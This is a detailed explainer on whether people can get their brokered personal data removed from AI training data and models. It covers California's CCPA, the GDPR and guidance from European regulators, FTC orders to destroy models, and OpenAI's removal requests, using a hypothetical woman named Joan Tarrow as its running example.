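| It crawled a people-search page with her number, which came from a warranty card | No | Unclear |
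| It crawled a page with her address, which came from a deed | No | No |

Most of the other exemptions fit brokered data poorly. The research exemption requires the person's informed consent. The internal-use exemption depends on what the person would expect from their relationship with the company, and Joan has no relationship with a developer that crawled her page. A developer might claim that deleting training data interferes with its freedom of speech, which the CCPA also protects, but it would need to explain how deleting her phone number restricts that speech.

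### Checking who is asking

A company only has to act on a deletion request it can verify. For people without an account, the CCPA's regulations suggest comparing two or three details they provide with details the company already holds. This works reasonably well for a shop that knows what a customer bought, but it proves very little for a people-search site, because anyone who has read a person's page knows their name, address and phone number.

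A developer could reasonably check identity less strictly for deletion requests than for access requests. Removing Joan's number from a training corpus at a stranger's request would not harm her, but sending the stranger everything the corpus contained about her could. The developer might still worry about people impersonating someone else to erase unflattering news stories, but it could handle a request to delete one phone number more easily than a request to delete everything about a person.

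Finding the data may be a bigger problem than checking Joan's identity. A developer can search its corpus for her number, but it can't search the weights. Under section 1798.145(j) of the CCPA, a business doesn't have to link information to a person if it doesn't normally keep that information in a form that counts as personal. Developers could cite this to argue that they don't have to search a model for Joan's data. The argument is weaker if she has shown that the model outputs her number, because she has then made the link herself.

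### If the weights do count

The CCPA gives a company 45 days to carry out a deletion request, and another 45 when reasonably necessary. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days, so a company that started within about a month of the request could retrain a model of that size by the extended deadline.

The developer would also have trouble arguing that deletion costs too much. The exception for disproportionate effort follows the duty to notify third parties, and reads most naturally as applying only to that duty. There is no similar exception for deleting data from the company's own records. If a court decided that weights were records containing Joan's phone number, and that a filter didn't count as deletion, the developer might have to spend millions of dollars to remove one phone number. A court would have a strong practical reason to avoid that result, either by accepting a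 filter or by finding that the model doesn't contain her number.

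## What do European regulators require of companies that train models?

European regulators expect AI developers to erase people's data from a training corpus on request, and they treat many trained models as containing personal data. But they don't expect a developer to retrain a model every time someone asks, and France's regulator accepts output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, also protects brokered data better than California law does, because it has no general exemption for public information and normally requires a broker that erases a record to tell the companies that received it.

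Each EU country has its own authority to enforce the GDPR. The authorities agree on common interpretations through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final rulings on what the law means. Joan Tarrow can't normally use the GDPR while she lives in Fresno and American companies hold her data. But suppose she retires to Lyon, where a French broker puts her new address and phone number on a people-search site and sells its file to a Paris developer, which trains a language model on it. The GDPR applies to both companies.

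### Erasure and objection

Article 17 lets Joan demand erasure on any of six grounds, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists. The most useful to her are that the company no longer needs the data, that it used the data unlawfully, and that she has successfully objected to its use. The other three apply when a person withdraws consent, when a law requires erasure, or when an online service collected the data from a child.

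A company can refuse to erase personal data if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics. The exception for research and statistics, which a developer might invoke for training, applies only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's phone number from a corpus of trillions of tokens would be very unlikely to do either.

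In Europe, information about Joan is personal data whether the company got it from her, a broker or a public register. Unlike in California, this includes her address from a deed, although its being public can affect whether a developer may use it.

Developers need a legal basis for using personal data. They can rarely get consent from everyone whose details are on the web, so they often rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on July 7, list three conditions for this basis. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh the developer's interest.

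A developer can improve its case by leaving some sources out. The draft suggests excluding sites where personal data is freely accessible but people can't be expected to know this. The EDPB says this could include an online directory where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, a description that fits people-search sites well. The draft doesn't ban crawling such sites, but a developer that crawled them would have more trouble showing that it had a legal basis. If it had none, Joan could demand erasure because it had used her data unlawfully.

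Even if the developer had a legal basis, Article 21 lets Joan object to its use of her data for reasons related to her own situation, such as a stalker who is looking for her. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the broker uses her data for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using. The EDPB allows some leeway for developers that collect such data by accident despite trying to filter it out. A developer that knowingly bought a broker's file with a category like "Diabetes Interest" could hardly claim to have collected it by accident.

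### Finding out about the data

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that got Joan's data from someone else to tell her that it has the data and where it came from, because she can't object to training she doesn't know about. The CNIL's *Informing data subjects*, guidance from France's data protection authority, gives a deadline of one month after the company obtains the data. For particularly sensitive data, the CNIL also recommends waiting between notifying people and starting training, so that they can act while the data is still easy to remove.

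A company doesn't have to notify people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies must weigh the effort against the effect on people, taking into account how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. In one of its examples, a developer collects 20 years of social-media and forum posts that don't directly identify their authors, and may publish a general notice instead. In another, a developer collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must notify each of them.

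A broker's file may cover millions of people, but it often contains their email addresses, and the data is usually recent enough to sell. A developer that bought such a file would therefore have a weaker case for not notifying those people individually than one that crawled the web. Even if it were exempt from notifying them individually, it would still have to publish a notice identifying its sources as precisely as possible. For scraped datasets obtained from another company, the European Data Protection Board recommends that the notice also explain how to contact that company.

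Joan can also use her right of access to ask the developer directly. It must give her a copy of her data, tell her who received it, and share any available information about its source. In principle, she could then trace the data from one company to the next, although CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) accepts that a developer doesn't always have to record where each piece of training data came from.

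### Telling the companies that received the data

Under Article 19, a company that erases data must notify every recipient to which it disclosed the data. If Joan gets the Lyon broker to erase her record, the broker has to tell the developer in Paris. California's Delete Act doesn't apply to buyers. The CCPA should come closer to Article 19 from January 2027, but only for people who write to each broker themselves.

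The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models mentions that a developer may in turn have to notify a company that uses its model. A deletion request to a people-search site could therefore lead a developer to notify a bank whose chatbot runs on a model trained on the site's data. But Article 19 only requires a notice. Whether the developer or the bank must then erase anything depends on its own duties under Article 17.

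The people-search page raises a different problem, because the broker may not know who copied it. Article 17 partly covers this. A company that made data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies removed. The Court of Justice decided a similar case, *Proximus* (2022), about a Belgian telephone directory. A man had his details removed, but they reappeared after his phone company sent the directory an update. The court held that the directory had to tell the phone company, and other directories it had supplied, that he no longer consented. Under this reasoning, a broker may have to notify the source of the data as well as its buyers.

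Article 19 doesn't apply if notifying recipients is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL says this depends on the available technology and the cost. A broker that sold a file to 12 customers could easily email all of them, but the publisher of a free dataset with two million downloads may not know who has it. The CNIL therefore recommends that publishers log downloads or distribute data through an interface that can pass on changes. It also recommends licenses that require users to apply later erasures to their own copies.

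### How companies handle erasure requests

Thirty-two European authorities reviewed how organizations comply with the right to erasure in 2025. They contacted nearly 8,000 organizations, and 764 responded. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, and a few rated it high. Those that conducted formal investigations found that organizations usually dealt with requests and mostly had valid reasons when they refused.

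The EDPB identified seven recurring problems:

- no proper internal procedure for handling requests
- too little staff training
- too little information for the people making requests
- misuse of the exceptions, or uncertainty about them
- unclear limits on how long to keep data
- difficulty deleting data from backups
- poor anonymization

The last problem is the most relevant to AI training because a company can keep using data it has properly anonymized. Some organizations had only masked part of a record or replaced names with codes and treated this as deletion.

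The review provides little evidence about brokers or AI developers. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, and most of the organizations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Their work is very different from that of a company that trains on billions of web pages. Participation was often voluntary, and some authorities accepted anonymous answers. None of the seven problems concerned trained models.

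### Does a model contain personal data?

European authorities disagreed on this question in 2024. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concluded that language models don't store personal data. This is apparently the German paper that California's business groups quoted when asking for a veto of AB 1008. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg paper's conclusion controversial.

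A language model splits the name Mia Müller into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each is to follow the others. The commissioner argues that "ller" often following "Mü" is a pattern in German, not information about a woman named Mia. By contrast, the codes that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, point to a particular person or to something that person owns or uses.

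This reasonably describes what a model learns from a common surname, but it is much less convincing for a phone number. The tokens "559", "555" and "0142" mean nothing separately, but a model that outputs them in that order after Joan's name has stored a fact about her.

The commissioner also argues that extracting training data takes expertise and money, may be illegal in Germany, and requires the original training data to check the results. These obstacles matter because European law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. In one experiment, researchers extracted data from ChatGPT for about $200, but the commissioner answers that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

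Researchers need such a comparison to measure how much a model has memorized, but someone looking for Joan could check her number by calling it. Models have produced real phone numbers in response to ordinary prompts.

If the Hamburg view is right, Joan can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot produces about her, but she has no rights over the model itself. Another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, was less categorical. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the authority thinks numbers encoding data can identify a person, and that providers therefore have to assess whether others could obtain personal data from a system's output.

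### The EDPB's test

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous, meaning that they contain no personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which the board issued in December 2024, rejects a general rule that they are. The board says training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if it takes a quite different form there, so authorities have to decide case by case.

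A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

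The test is demanding because both risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model could fail for memorizing a few hundred phone numbers, even if it retained nothing about anyone else. The board also includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer can't dismiss a phone number because it appears in only one answer out of 1,000. But the opinion gives no figure for "insignificant".

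Authorities should ask a developer for evidence that its model is anonymous rather than simply accept the claim. They can look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, what it did during training to limit memorization, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract personal data. They may require more evidence for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. The assessment should also consider people with direct access to the model, so an output filter on a chatbot wouldn't make an open-weight model anonymous.

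The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator takes a position close to the EDPB's. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office says that a company will rarely have a good reason to refuse to erase someone's data from its training data. The company doesn't have to erase models trained on that data unless they contain it or someone could use them to infer it. In its December 2024 response to consultations on generative AI, the regulator added that these models may embed training data in a form that lets people retrieve it.

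Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, England's High Court had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights didn't store Getty's photographs.

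### Models trained unlawfully

A developer may have broken the law before Joan contacts it, for example by training on a broker's file without a legal basis. The EDPB considers three scenarios, which differ in who uses the model afterwards and whether it still contains personal data.

| Who uses the model | Does it contain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trained it | Yes | May make the later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
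| A different company | Yes | The company must show that its own use is lawful, and authorities will ask whether it checked how the model was trained |
| Either | No | None on the use of the model, because the GDPR doesn't apply to it |

The second scenario is common because most businesses that use AI get their models from someone else. If a bank in Lyon runs its chatbot on the Paris developer's model, the bank should find out where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the law. It can't ignore such a finding. The riskier its use of the model, the more thorough its checks should be. A filter that the bank can't switch off may count in its favor, since it reduces the danger to the people in the data. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the board says such a declaration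 isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

The Hamburg commissioner takes the opposite view. If a model contains no personal data, only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, and the bank can go on using the model. Few banks could check a large training corpus themselves, so most would probably have to rely on the developer's answers and public rulings.

In the third scenario, a developer that trained a model unlawfully may keep using it if the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, although an authority can still punish the training. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorization, which would protect Joan's phone number, but it also lets them profit from data they had no right to use. If the model isn't anonymous, an authority can take stronger measures, including ordering the developer to erase the model.

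### When France expects retraining

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has published some of the most detailed guidance on individual requests. It says that people have rights over both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous, and that large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous. It recommends that developers specify whether their answer to a request concerns the training data or the model. Otherwise, someone who is told "we have deleted your data" might think it had been removed from the model too.

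The developer has to find her data before it can act. If it still has the training corpus, it should search there for her data and then test whether the model can produce what it found. The CNIL recommends keeping a set of prompts for this purpose. If the developer can't identify her data, it must let her provide more information, such as the address of the web page or a prompt that makes the model reveal her number. It also has to work out whether the number came from the model or from a web search. If it can't tell whether the model memorized her data, it should say that the model may have done so.

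When a model contains a person's data, the developer has to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the danger of revealing it against the cost of removing it. In one example from the CNIL, a public figure wants to be erased from a language model that correctly describes their job. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, a model for insurance companies reveals how much a person received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

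Joan's case is closer to the second because she isn't a public figure and a stranger could use her address to find her. But a general language model is presumably much larger than the insurance model in the CNIL's example and more expensive to retrain, so she would probably get a filter first.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution and lets developers handle many requests in one run. Developers normally have one month to respond, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. Three months would be long enough to retrain a model like Olmo 3. If a developer can't retrain in time, it can use a filter until the next version is ready. It should then give its customers the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only versions it keeps up to date.

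If retraining would be disproportionate, a filter can be a longer-term solution, but only if it works well and people can't get around it. That is hard to ensure for open-weight models. The CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general over a list of people who have objected. The gaps such a list leaves in a model's answers could reveal who is on it.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, warns that developers may have to grant deletion requests they can now refuse if methods for removing data improve. It is also working with other French bodies on PANAME, a project to build software that assesses whether a model processes personal data. The CNIL expects the software to help companies apply its recommendations.

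The EDPB's draft on scraping also acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a model reveals sensitive data, such as someone's health, the EDPB wants the developer to block that data immediately and consider unlearning in the longer term. Unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it could guarantee deletion, which current approximate methods can't. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting such limits but argues that its requirements don't always reflect them.

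### When the same data is personal for only one company

A broker might try to avoid these duties by removing names before it sells a file. Whether this works depends partly on the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026).

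Suppose the Lyon broker replaces Joan's name with a code, keeps the key and sells the rest of the file to the developer. If the developer has no realistic way to identify her, the file may be anonymous to the developer, and she can't ask it to erase anything. A file of shopping habits could be anonymous in this way, but not one that still includes her home address and phone number, because the developer could identify her without the key.

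Under the judgment, the broker must still disclose the sale. The court held that an organization must assess its duty to tell people about recipients from its own point of view, at the time it collects the data. The comments were personal data for the agency, so it had to tell people that it would share them, whether or not they were also personal data for Deloitte.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) applies the judgment to service providers and independent recipients. If the broker hires the developer to build a chatbot on its behalf, the developer has to treat the data as personal whenever the broker could identify people from it. If the developer buys the data for its own purposes, it has to treat the data as personal only if it could identify people itself.

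When data is published, the assessment has to consider what more people could learn from it. The draft cites a case about a press release that didn't name its subject. Because the release was meant for journalists, the court considered what an investigative journalist could find out. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights would have to consider what skilled strangers could extract from them.

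Under the draft, data is safe to treat as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis. Inference will probably be the hardest criterion for models to meet, because people may still be able to extract personal details from a model even though it usually contains no separate record to isolate. Both of the board's drafts were open for comment until October 30, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), so their wording may still change.

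### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under one amendment, information wouldn't be personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another company can. In February 2026, the EDPB and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions urged lawmakers not to adopt this change, arguing that it went further than the court's judgment and would narrow the definition of personal data.

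Another amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, but it would let people object to this use of their data without giving a reason. If Joan found out in time, she would no longer have to explain her situation to the developer. The proposal would also let developers keep sensitive data they had collected unintentionally if removing it took disproportionate effort, provided they kept it out of the model's answers. These amendments take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

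## Can an authority order a company to destroy a model?

Since 2019, the FTC has ordered several companies, including data brokers, to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. Joan Tarrow can demand that a broker delete her data, but she can't demand a model-deletion order, because the FTC chooses its own cases and acts only when a company has broken the law. The orders also bind the company at fault, while its buyers can generally keep their own models. The best-known orders covered specialized systems, such as face recognition software, which are probably much cheaper to replace than a large language model.

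### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The FTC mostly relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can violate it by breaking a promise about personal data, even in a state without a privacy law.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Commission issues opinion in Cambridge Analytica case* (2019) explains that the firm falsely promised these users it wouldn't download their names or other identifying information. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued that November, required the firm to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The firm also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with.

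The order probably changed little in practice. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC therefore won without defending the remedy against an opponent.

In 2021, the FTC used the remedy against a company that was still in business. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) describes two alleged deceptions. Everalbum claimed that face recognition stayed off unless users turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. It also told people who deactivated their accounts that it would delete their photos, but kept the photos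 indefinitely.

The conduct in the second allegation resembles ignoring a deletion request. By the same reasoning, a developer could violate Section 5 if it told Joan it had removed her phone number from a model when it had only blocked the number in the model's answers.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete its face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of faces, except those of people who agreed to let it keep them. Everalbum also had 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from its app's users, with no exception for consent.

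*FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data* (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021) describes the Everalbum settlement as apparently the first in which the FTC required a company to delete such intellectual property. However, two men involved with Cambridge Analytica, Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix, had settled on similar terms in 2019, according to a footnote in the FTC's Cambridge Analytica opinion. Everalbum had more to lose than they did, because face recognition was its main product.

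The next case had a different legal basis, the federal rule on children's online privacy, which allows fines. Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), violated the rule by collecting data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The FTC announced in 2022 that the companies would pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

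Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC's complaint was mainly about the harm Rite Aid caused by using an unreliable system without proper safeguards, so the agency had extended model deletion from cases of deceptively collected data to the careless use of a model. Its proposed order also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

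### What a company has to destroy

The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders very broad. Everalbum's order set no minimum share of the training data, so the company would have had to delete a model trained on ten million photographs even if only a hundred came from Ever. The same wording in an order against a language model's developer could require it to delete the whole model because of one broker's file. If the file described a million people in 40 tokens each, it would make up about seven millionths of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

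The FTC writes a new definition for each case, however, and small differences in wording could matter. Suppose a company has to destroy a model, but has trained a second model only on the first one's answers. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated" in part from the data, which would probably include the second model. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the users' biometric information, so the company could argue that it didn't use that information to develop the second model.

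Companies have to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. The FTC can ask for records and interview employees, but Everalbum's order didn't require an outside expert to examine the models. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted everything on time. It said the technology it was selling ranked among the best in the world and had been trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from suppliers whose contracts required them to get consent.

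This could mean the order worked as intended, since the company had to compete using lawfully obtained images. But Paravision had closed the Ever app about seven months before the order took effect, and it didn't explain in its report when it built the replacement models. If they were already finished when the order took effect, losing the old ones may have done the company very little harm.

### The orders against data brokers

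The FTC has used the same remedy against brokers that sell the locations of people's phones. Location records can show who visits an abortion clinic, a mosque or a domestic violence shelter. In 2024 the FTC settled with X-Mode (now Outlogic), with InMarket, and with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel.

The orders against X-Mode and Gravy apply to location data that the brokers collected without people's clear consent, and to "data products" made from it. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for X-Mode defines a data product as any model, algorithm or derived data that the company developed at least partly with this location data and has in its custody or control. The definition includes predictions and audience segments, which are lists of people who share a trait. FTC investigators found nearly 2,000 such lists at InMarket, including "parents of preschoolers" and "Christian church goers".

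Destroying a broker's models also means destroying its guesses about people. The orders explicitly cover models, while California's DROP rules leave unclear whether models must be deleted, but the orders apply only to the companies that signed them.

The table compares some of these orders, including what each company had to do about others that had received the data.

| Company | What it must destroy besides the original data | What it must do about recipients |
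|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Derived algorithms, equations and information | Give the FTC a list of them |
| Everalbum (2021) | Face embeddings, models and algorithms | Nothing |
| Rite Aid (proposed 2023) | Algorithms and other products made with the images | Direct third parties to delete the images and anything developed with them |
| X-Mode (2024) | Models, algorithms and derived data | Tell customers of the past three years that the FTC requires deletion or an accepted alternative |
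| Gravy Analytics and Venntel (2025) | Models, algorithms and derived data | Same as X-Mode |

The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Gravy lets the company keep data products if people consented, or if it deidentifies the products or makes them non-sensitive. According to the FTC's announcement, InMarket's final order also requires the company to destroy products made from its location data, with an exception for consent. The FTC (2025) approved Gravy's final order by five votes to none in January 2025, when the remedy had support from commissioners of both parties.

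Gravy's exception for deidentified products could spare some models from destruction. A model that predicts how many people will visit a shopping center on a Saturday may contain nothing that anyone could link to a particular phone. A model that predicts where each phone will be at night would be much harder to deidentify, because a phone's location at night usually reveals where its owner lives.

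### What happens at the brokers' customers

Suppose X-Mode had sold a file containing Joan's movements to an AI developer, which trained a model on it. X-Mode must destroy its own models and tell the developer that the FTC requires X-Mode's location data to be deleted, deidentified or made non-sensitive. The notice doesn't have to mention models that customers trained. The developer's model is outside X-Mode's custody, so it isn't one of the data products X-Mode must destroy.

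Both orders bind the brokers' employees and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. An ordinary customer that bought a file and used it independently probably isn't acting together with the broker. If the developer ignored the notice, the FTC would normally have to bring a separate case and show that the developer itself had acted unfairly or deceptively.

Even so, these orders do more about buyers than California's Delete Act, which doesn't require brokers to notify buyers. X-Mode and Gravy must either let people find out who received their location data or give them a way to request deletion from every recipient's commercial databases. A broker that chooses the second option must instruct the recipients to honor the requests, ask them for written confirmation, and report back to the person within 90 days.

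X-Mode and Gravy must also mark their data so that they can detect forbidden resale, for example by planting fake records in it. If a planted record turns up at a company that never bought the file, the broker knows that one of its customers passed it on. But this helps little when the file has gone to an AI developer that keeps its training data private.

Kochava, another location broker, fought the FTC in court for years before settling. The FTC announced the proposed order on May 4, 2026 (White & Case, *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*, 2026). If Kochava can't confirm that people consented, it would have to delete their sensitive location data or make it non-sensitive (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). People could also ask who had received their precise location (AdExchanger, *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive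 Data Without Consent*). The order would last ten years, half as long as comparable earlier ones.

### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a company that develops face recognition, nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and that the companies signed no formal agreement and put no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. OkCupid didn't tell its users, although its privacy policy ruled out such sharing.

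The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, on March 30, 2026. The settlement imposed no fine and, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, didn't require anyone to delete data. It bars the two companies from misrepresenting what they do with personal information. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the photos with third parties. The Next Web notes that Clarifai didn't disclose how long it had used the models. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked whether other models were derived from the deleted ones.

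Clarifai was in much the same position as a developer that buys a data broker's file, although OkCupid isn't a broker because it deals directly with its users. The users' complaint was against OkCupid, whose settlement did nothing about the models. The models disappeared only because Clarifai deleted them, 12 years after it received the photos. Few developers would still want a face recognition model from 2014, so Clarifai may not have given up much.

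Authorities can also act against the company that received the data. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model that it had built with data on users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. The users had not agreed to the transfer of their data. According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, European authorities can also order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, at least if the model still contains personal data.

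Law360 interprets the OkCupid settlement as a sign that the FTC may be moving away from deletion, which was common in its privacy settlements under its previous chair, Lina Khan. Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy has to solve the problem. It is too early to conclude that the FTC has abandoned deletion, because the Kochava settlement five weeks later requires the deletion of some data.

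### Does it deter companies?

Supporters of model deletion argue that it takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. Deleting only the training data would leave the company with the model, which is usually worth more. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this argument in the Federal Register's notice on Everalbum. He pointed out that in 2019 the FTC had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data, and he called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

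Model destruction matters more because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Everalbum and OkCupid paid nothing. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use one of its main court powers to make companies hand over past profits. Lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe model destruction as a powerful new tool for the FTC in particular. It could hurt a large company more than the fines California has imposed on unregistered brokers, most of which would barely affect a company that size.

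Model deletion might not survive a serious legal challenge. People often call it "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal term for giving up unlawful profits, which the Supreme Court has restricted. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that destroying a model isn't disgorgement, according to a review of his article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. On that view, the FTC may be able to continue ordering deletion. Model deletion has also barely come up in litigation, according to the review. Most of the companies agreed to it in settlements, so judges have had little reason to examine its limits.

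An order to destroy a model is also a weaker deterrent if it comes late. The FTC opened its investigation of OkCupid after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled in 2026. Leading developers replace their models far more often than that, so they would lose almost nothing if ordered to destroy a model they had already retired. They would lose much more if the order also covered newer models built from the old one's weights.

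A developer that buys a file of personal data from a broker risks losing its model only if an authority can show that the developer itself broke the law. It can reduce that risk by asking the broker for a written assurance that people consented, whether or not the assurance is true. The FTC could make such purchases riskier by treating a failure to check the source of the data as an unfair practice. Settlements already require X-Mode, Gravy and Kochava to check that their suppliers got people's consent, but those requirements don't apply to AI developers in general.

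### Is it out of proportion?

Critics object that model deletion can destroy far more than the company gained unlawfully. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warns that model deletion may become a standard penalty even when models aren't the real issue, as in the Kurbo case. If Kurbo had no models trained on children's data, the requirement to delete them had no effect on it. The warning is more persuasive for future cases, in which a company might lose a valuable model over a minor violation.

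The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that the remedy can even undermine the principles it is meant to promote. It proposes considering how well the remedy responds to the harm and how it affects everyone in the model's supply chain, and calls for a wider range of remedies.

Destroying Everalbum's model responded fairly directly to the harm, because the company had used people's faces to build a product without their agreement. Destruction would make less sense for a general language model that had trained on one unlawful file among billions of web pages. If the model had memorized Joan's address, destroying the model would stop it from revealing the address, but the broker and other people-search sites could still publish her address. Every business that relied on the model would have to find another, including those that had never heard of the broker. If the developer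 had published the weights, destroying its own copy wouldn't affect the copies that other people had downloaded.

The developer would also lose what the model had learned from all its lawful data. It could retrain a model like Olmo 3 within the 90 days that Everalbum had, but a leading commercial model would cost far more to replace and might take too long. Supporters could reply that the threat of this loss would make developers check a file before training on it, and that a company shouldn't escape the remedy by mixing unlawful data with enough lawful data.

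An authority could instead order the developer to delete the file at once, block the personal details it contained, and retire the model once a version trained without the file was ready. The developer would still pay for retraining, but its customers wouldn't be cut off. Gravy's order lets the company keep a model that it has deidentified, which is another possible compromise. A language model's developer might try to meet that condition with approximate unlearning. Researchers have recovered so much supposedly removed data from models treated this way that the FTC would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence than a sworn statement.

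## What do AI companies do when someone asks to be removed?

OpenAI offers to keep a person's details out of ChatGPT's answers, and it has told at least one person that it would also leave verified details out of future training. It doesn't offer to change models it has already trained. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, promise instead to filter their training data and publish new weights regularly. Removal is simpler for assistants that search the web, because they can't open a people-search page once the broker has taken it down.

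### Asking OpenAI

Joan Tarrow can ask OpenAI to keep her phone number out of ChatGPT's answers even if she has never had an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, she has to submit a request called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". She must list the details that appear, link to chats where ChatGPT gave them, and explain precisely why they are inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. She must also prove her identity, for example with a government-issued ID.

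The links may be the hardest part to provide. If ChatGPT gives her number in one answer out of 1,000, she would have to ask about 1,000 times on average to get a chat she could link to. If it normally declines to give out private people's numbers, she may never get such a chat, even though someone with a cleverer prompt could still get her number.

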